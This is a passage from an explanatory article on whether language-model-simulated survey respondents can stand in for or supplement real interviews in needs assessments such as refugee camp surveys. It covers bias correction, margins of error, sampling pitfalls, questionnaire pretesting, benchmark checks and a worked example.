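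A simulation can get the average exactly right and still not reduce the number of interviews needed. If 60% of a camp want water and the model gives every person a 60% chance of wanting it, the average is correct, but the predictions don't distinguish the people who want water from those who don't. A simulation's worth in respondents measures the accuracy of such averages, so it does not show how much rectification would gain.

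Better models will probably raise the correlation, but only so far, because people with identical personas still get the same prediction.

### Tests of the correction

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues tried rectification on two American surveys in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025). In one, about 8,500 people listed everything they had eaten in the past 24 hours, and the researchers estimated average energy intake, which was 1,766 kilocalories. The other was a Pew panel, from which they took two questions, one on whether people lived better than their parents had at the same age and one on how well Supreme Court justices kept their political views out of their decisions.

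Four small models simulated the answers in four ways. The researchers then drew 100 real participants at random and used their answers for the correction. The table shows averages over the three questions, with errors as a percentage of the true value.

| What the model had to work with | Error without interviews | Error after correction | 100 interviews count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background facts | 56% | 4% | 104 |
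| A persona based on earlier answers | 51% | 5% | 107 |
| Training on earlier answers to the same survey | 35% | 3% | 102 |
| Training on other opinion questions | 86% | 3% | 101 |

Without interviews, all four methods did worse on average than a baseline that used no language model. The baseline reused people's food intake from an earlier day and picked opinion answers at random, and its error was 24%. One model's simulated diets contained more than four times as much energy as the real ones.

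The correction removed most of the error, but mainly because 100 random interviews are fairly accurate by themselves. The best weights averaged 0.15 for diet, and 0.3 and 0.05 for the two opinion questions, so the simulation had little influence on the result. The largest average gain, 14%, was for diet, and it appears to be the source of the 15% in Gligorić's example. Gains shrank as the researchers added interviews. When they gave the simulation full weight, the corrected estimates from 100 interviews were only as precise as 57 to 68 interviews would be alone. The formula predicts a loss of about this size for a correlation of 0.2.

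Wei and Zhu ran a larger test on 83 questions from two American surveys of health and social attitudes. They used census survey records of more than three million people to represent the whole population. The best language models improved the survey estimates as much as 2.6% to 2.8% more respondents would have. Ordinary statistical models trained on earlier rounds of the same surveys gave an improvement equal to 7.5% to 12.2% more respondents. On self-rated health, however, GPT-5 mini did about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 real answers. A language model could therefore be useful for a new question, when an agency has no earlier answers to train on.

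*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reports that correcting simulated answers with real ones reduced squared error by 3.6% on one set of questions and 1.5% on another. For 26 of the 68 questions in the first set and 40 of the 133 in the second, the best weight for the simulated answers was zero. Asking more people the questions that the model predicted badly, and fewer people the others, brought the total reductions to 11.4% and 10.5%. Under the paper's rule, if the model leaves four times as much variation unexplained on a question about safety as on one about food, the safety question gets twice as many interviews. To know before the survey begins which questions the model will predict badly, an agency needs an archive of past questions with both real and simulated answers.

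These gains are for the whole population, and one correction for everyone can make a group's estimate worse. Krsteski and colleagues checked seven groups in the diet survey. The error fell for six but rose for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%. Suppose a model understates the need for water by 20 points among newly arrived families, who make up 30% of a camp, and is exactly right about everyone else. The average gap is 6 points. Adding it to every estimate leaves the estimate for new arrivals 14 points too low and makes the estimate for everyone else 6 points too high. An agency can avoid this by correcting each group separately, but then it needs enough interviews in each group.

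### Confidence sets

Rectification requires real answers to the question being studied. Huang and colleagues' method is for agencies that have only simulated answers to that question but have real answers to similar ones. It leaves the simulated estimate unchanged and puts a margin around it wide enough to allow for the model's errors. Statisticians call the resulting range a confidence interval or, for several quantities, a confidence set.

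The margin of error is roughly that of a survey with as many respondents as the model was worth on the similar questions, so it can be too wide to be useful. For a model worth 20 respondents, the 95% margin is at least 22 points either way on an evenly divided question. If that model estimated that 45% of a camp wanted water, the true share could be anywhere from 23% to 67%.

The method works however bad the model is, but the guarantee is an average over many questions. A 95% margin can miss the truth on one question in 20, and the agency can't tell which. The guarantee is also weaker when there are few questions to learn from. With 100 questions, the margin is guaranteed to contain the truth only about 81% of the time instead of 95%, although the margins came close to their targets in the researchers' tests.

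The new question also has to resemble the old ones. For GPT-4o, a margin based on questions about Americans' opinions would be about 13 points, but predictions of pupils' maths answers would need about 22. An agency that set its margins using questions about food could be similarly overconfident in simulated answers about safety.

### Who has to be interviewed

Both methods assume that the interviews are a random sample of the population concerned. Suppose half the adults in a camp have phones, and 60% of them name water as their first need, compared with 80% of those without phones. The true figure for the camp is then 70%. An agency that phones 100 people will get about 60%, and rectification will move the simulated figure from 45% to about 60%. The 90% margin of error is about 8 points, so the agency would wrongly rule out the true figure. Wei and Zhu caution that the method does not correct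 for people who refuse or cannot be reached. The test by Krsteski and colleagues could not reveal this problem, because they drew their 100 people from those who had already taken part.

Rectification also needs an up-to-date list of the population that includes the traits used in the personas. Suppose that a list from January shows 30% of a camp as newly arrived, but the share is 50% by June. The model predicts that 70% of new arrivals and 40% of other residents will name water, which averages to 49% for the people on the list and 55% for a random sample in June. At full weight, the correction lowers an accurate interview result by 6 points. UNHCR's registration records could provide a current list in some camps. For newly displaced people in Somalia, REACH had no accurate population figures.

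### Pretesting a questionnaire

Simulation is less risky for pretesting, when researchers choose and revise questions before a survey begins, though a bad simulation might lead them to drop a good question.

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, tested this use on a yearly survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county. They wrote personas for 1,271 participants from 2025, including their answers to 258 questions, and had GPT-4.1 answer 22 questions that were not in the 2025 survey. They registered their predictions on 8 July 2026, before the new round started, so the model could not have memorized the results. Then 1,161 residents answered the questions.

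The main aim was to rank the questions, because a survey designer with limited space has to choose which to keep. The table shows how well the predicted rankings correlated with the real ones.

| Questions ranked by | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 |
| How much the answers vary | 0.31 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 |
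| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 |

Two simple predictions based only on the 2025 answers reached 0.22 and 0.19 for the average answer, so the model clearly improved on them. It missed the researchers' threshold for predicting variation in answers, which a survey designer would use to drop questions that everyone answers alike. It also failed on political differences, although these were so small in Baltimore that two halves of the real sample agreed on the ranking only at 0.35.

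The simulated percentages were often wrong. In the simulation, 85% of residents said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real residents. The simulation also overstated how much residents knew. Only 4% of simulated residents knew nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, compared with 56% of real residents.

An aid agency could use such rankings to decide which draft questions to try out in a camp first. It would have less data to work with than the study did, since few displaced people will have answered 258 survey questions a year earlier. The study also did not test whether simulated respondents notice confusing wording, which is the use that Gligorić, one of its co-authors, has proposed. Bafna and colleagues still recommend a pilot with real people and note that professional guidance for survey researchers keeps people involved in every step that uses AI.

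### What a needs assessment should require

An agency needs stricter checks when simulated figures help decide who gets aid. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) provides a starting point, with eleven tests that compare nine models with twenty sources of human answers. All four researchers work at Artificial Societies, the company the benchmark is named after, but the results are not favorable to simulation. The researchers set no general pass mark, because the evidence a simulation needs depends on its use.

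An agency should begin by checking the simulation against fresh interviews from the population and weeks being simulated. The benchmark's sources are all public, so their results may have been in the models' training data. The agency should finalize the simulated answers before the first interview, as the Baltimore researchers did, so that nobody can adjust the prompt until the figures match.

It should then compare the answers group by group and interview extra people from the groups likely to be worst off, because an ordinary sample is often too small to compare groups. In one of the benchmark's datasets, only one of 400 combinations of question and group had enough respondents for a comparison, and in another dataset, none did.

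The simulation also has to be more accurate than cheaper alternatives, such as the previous survey, an average of neighbouring camps, or an ordinary statistical model. If the previous survey's figure is just as accurate, the agency has no reason to use the simulation.

A simulation can match the percentage of people who gave each answer and still be wrong about how the answers go together. Chidichimo and colleagues wrote a program that drew each answer separately, in the same proportions as real people's answers. It reproduced the answers to each question closely, but its correlations between personality traits were off by 0.17 on average. Another program that kept the links between questions was off by only 0.04. Suppose 31% of households in a camp lack safe water and 40% lack enough food. If the two problems are unrelated, about 12% of households have both, but the true share could be as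 high as 31%. An agency deciding how many families need urgent help has to check how the answers go together. It should also check that the model's probabilities are calibrated.

Repeat runs show how much an estimate depends on chance and on details of the prompt. The agency should reword the questions, reverse the answer options and try other versions of the model, and repeat the checks before it switches to a new version. But stable answers are not evidence of accuracy. When researchers asked people the same personality question twice, their answers matched about 73% of the time. Most of the models they tested were more consistent, and one gave the same answer 99% of the time.

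The agency should decide in advance how large an error it can accept, based on how much harm it would do to miss people in need. If 1,000 families have just arrived and the agency is not willing to overlook more than 100 that lack safe water, it can accept a simulation that understates the share of those families lacking safe water by at most 10 percentage points. It could allow a larger overstatement, because wasting money on extra water is less harmful than making people ill by supplying too little. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a similar rule for experiments, which is that researchers should abandon the model if its estimated bias is at least as large as the effect they want to detect, because no number of simulated answers would then be enough.

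Finally, the agency should publish the model's name and version, the prompts, the date of the population list, the number of interviews and the results of every check, including those the simulation failed. If it used rectification, it should report the weight, since a weight of 0.05 means that the figure comes almost entirely from interviews. It should also report the number of unusable answers. One model in the benchmark failed to rate the statement "Tell the truth" in 478 of 512 attempts, apparently because it treated the statement as an instruction.

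### The checks in one camp

In a hypothetical camp of 10,000 households, a model has used the registration list to estimate each household's chance of lacking safe water. The agency accepts estimates that are up to 10 percentage points too low in any group. Interviewers visit 155 randomly chosen households in each of three groups, and the agency also has a survey from six months earlier.

| Time in the camp | Households | Interviews | Simulation | Earlier survey |
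|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than a year | 6,000 | 20% | 25% | 22% |
| One month to a year | 3,000 | 40% | 35% | 42% |
| Less than a month | 1,000 | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 31% | 30% | 32% |

The simulated total is almost exactly right, but the simulation misses 300 of the 700 newly arrived families that lack safe water. The earlier survey, which needed no model, misses 100. For households that came between a month and a year ago, the simulation is 5 points too low, which seems acceptable. But with 155 interviews, the true share could be as high as about 46%, or 11 points above the simulated figure, so the check does not show whether the simulation is accurate enough for this group.

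An ordinary survey with a 10-point margin needs 68 households per group, or 204 for the three groups. With 68 per group, even a perfect simulation would fail the check half the time, because chance would often push the real result above the simulated one and the agency could not rule out an error of more than 10 points. For a perfect simulation to pass four times out of five, the agency needs about 155 households per group, or 465 in all.

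After 465 interviews, the agency knows the share in each group to within about 7 points and has little use for the simulated figures. It could still use the simulation for rectification, but at a correlation of 0.2 between simulated and real answers, the result would be about as precise as 484 interviews alone.

The repeat runs need no interviews, and the other checks can all use the same interviews. The fieldwork is worthwhile only if the results apply beyond the households visited. Suppose the agency works in 20 similar camps. Checking the simulation in five of them, chosen at random, takes 2,325 interviews, while a plain survey of all 20 takes 4,080. If the simulation passes in all five, the agency saves 1,755 interviews. If it fails, the agency has to survey the other 15 camps, for a total of 5,385 interviews.

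Passing the check would not be conclusive either. If the simulation were wrong in five of the 20 camps, there would be about a one in five chance that none of them was among the five checked. The check also could not include a camp that interviewers cannot enter, so the results would apply there only if its residents resembled those of the other camps.
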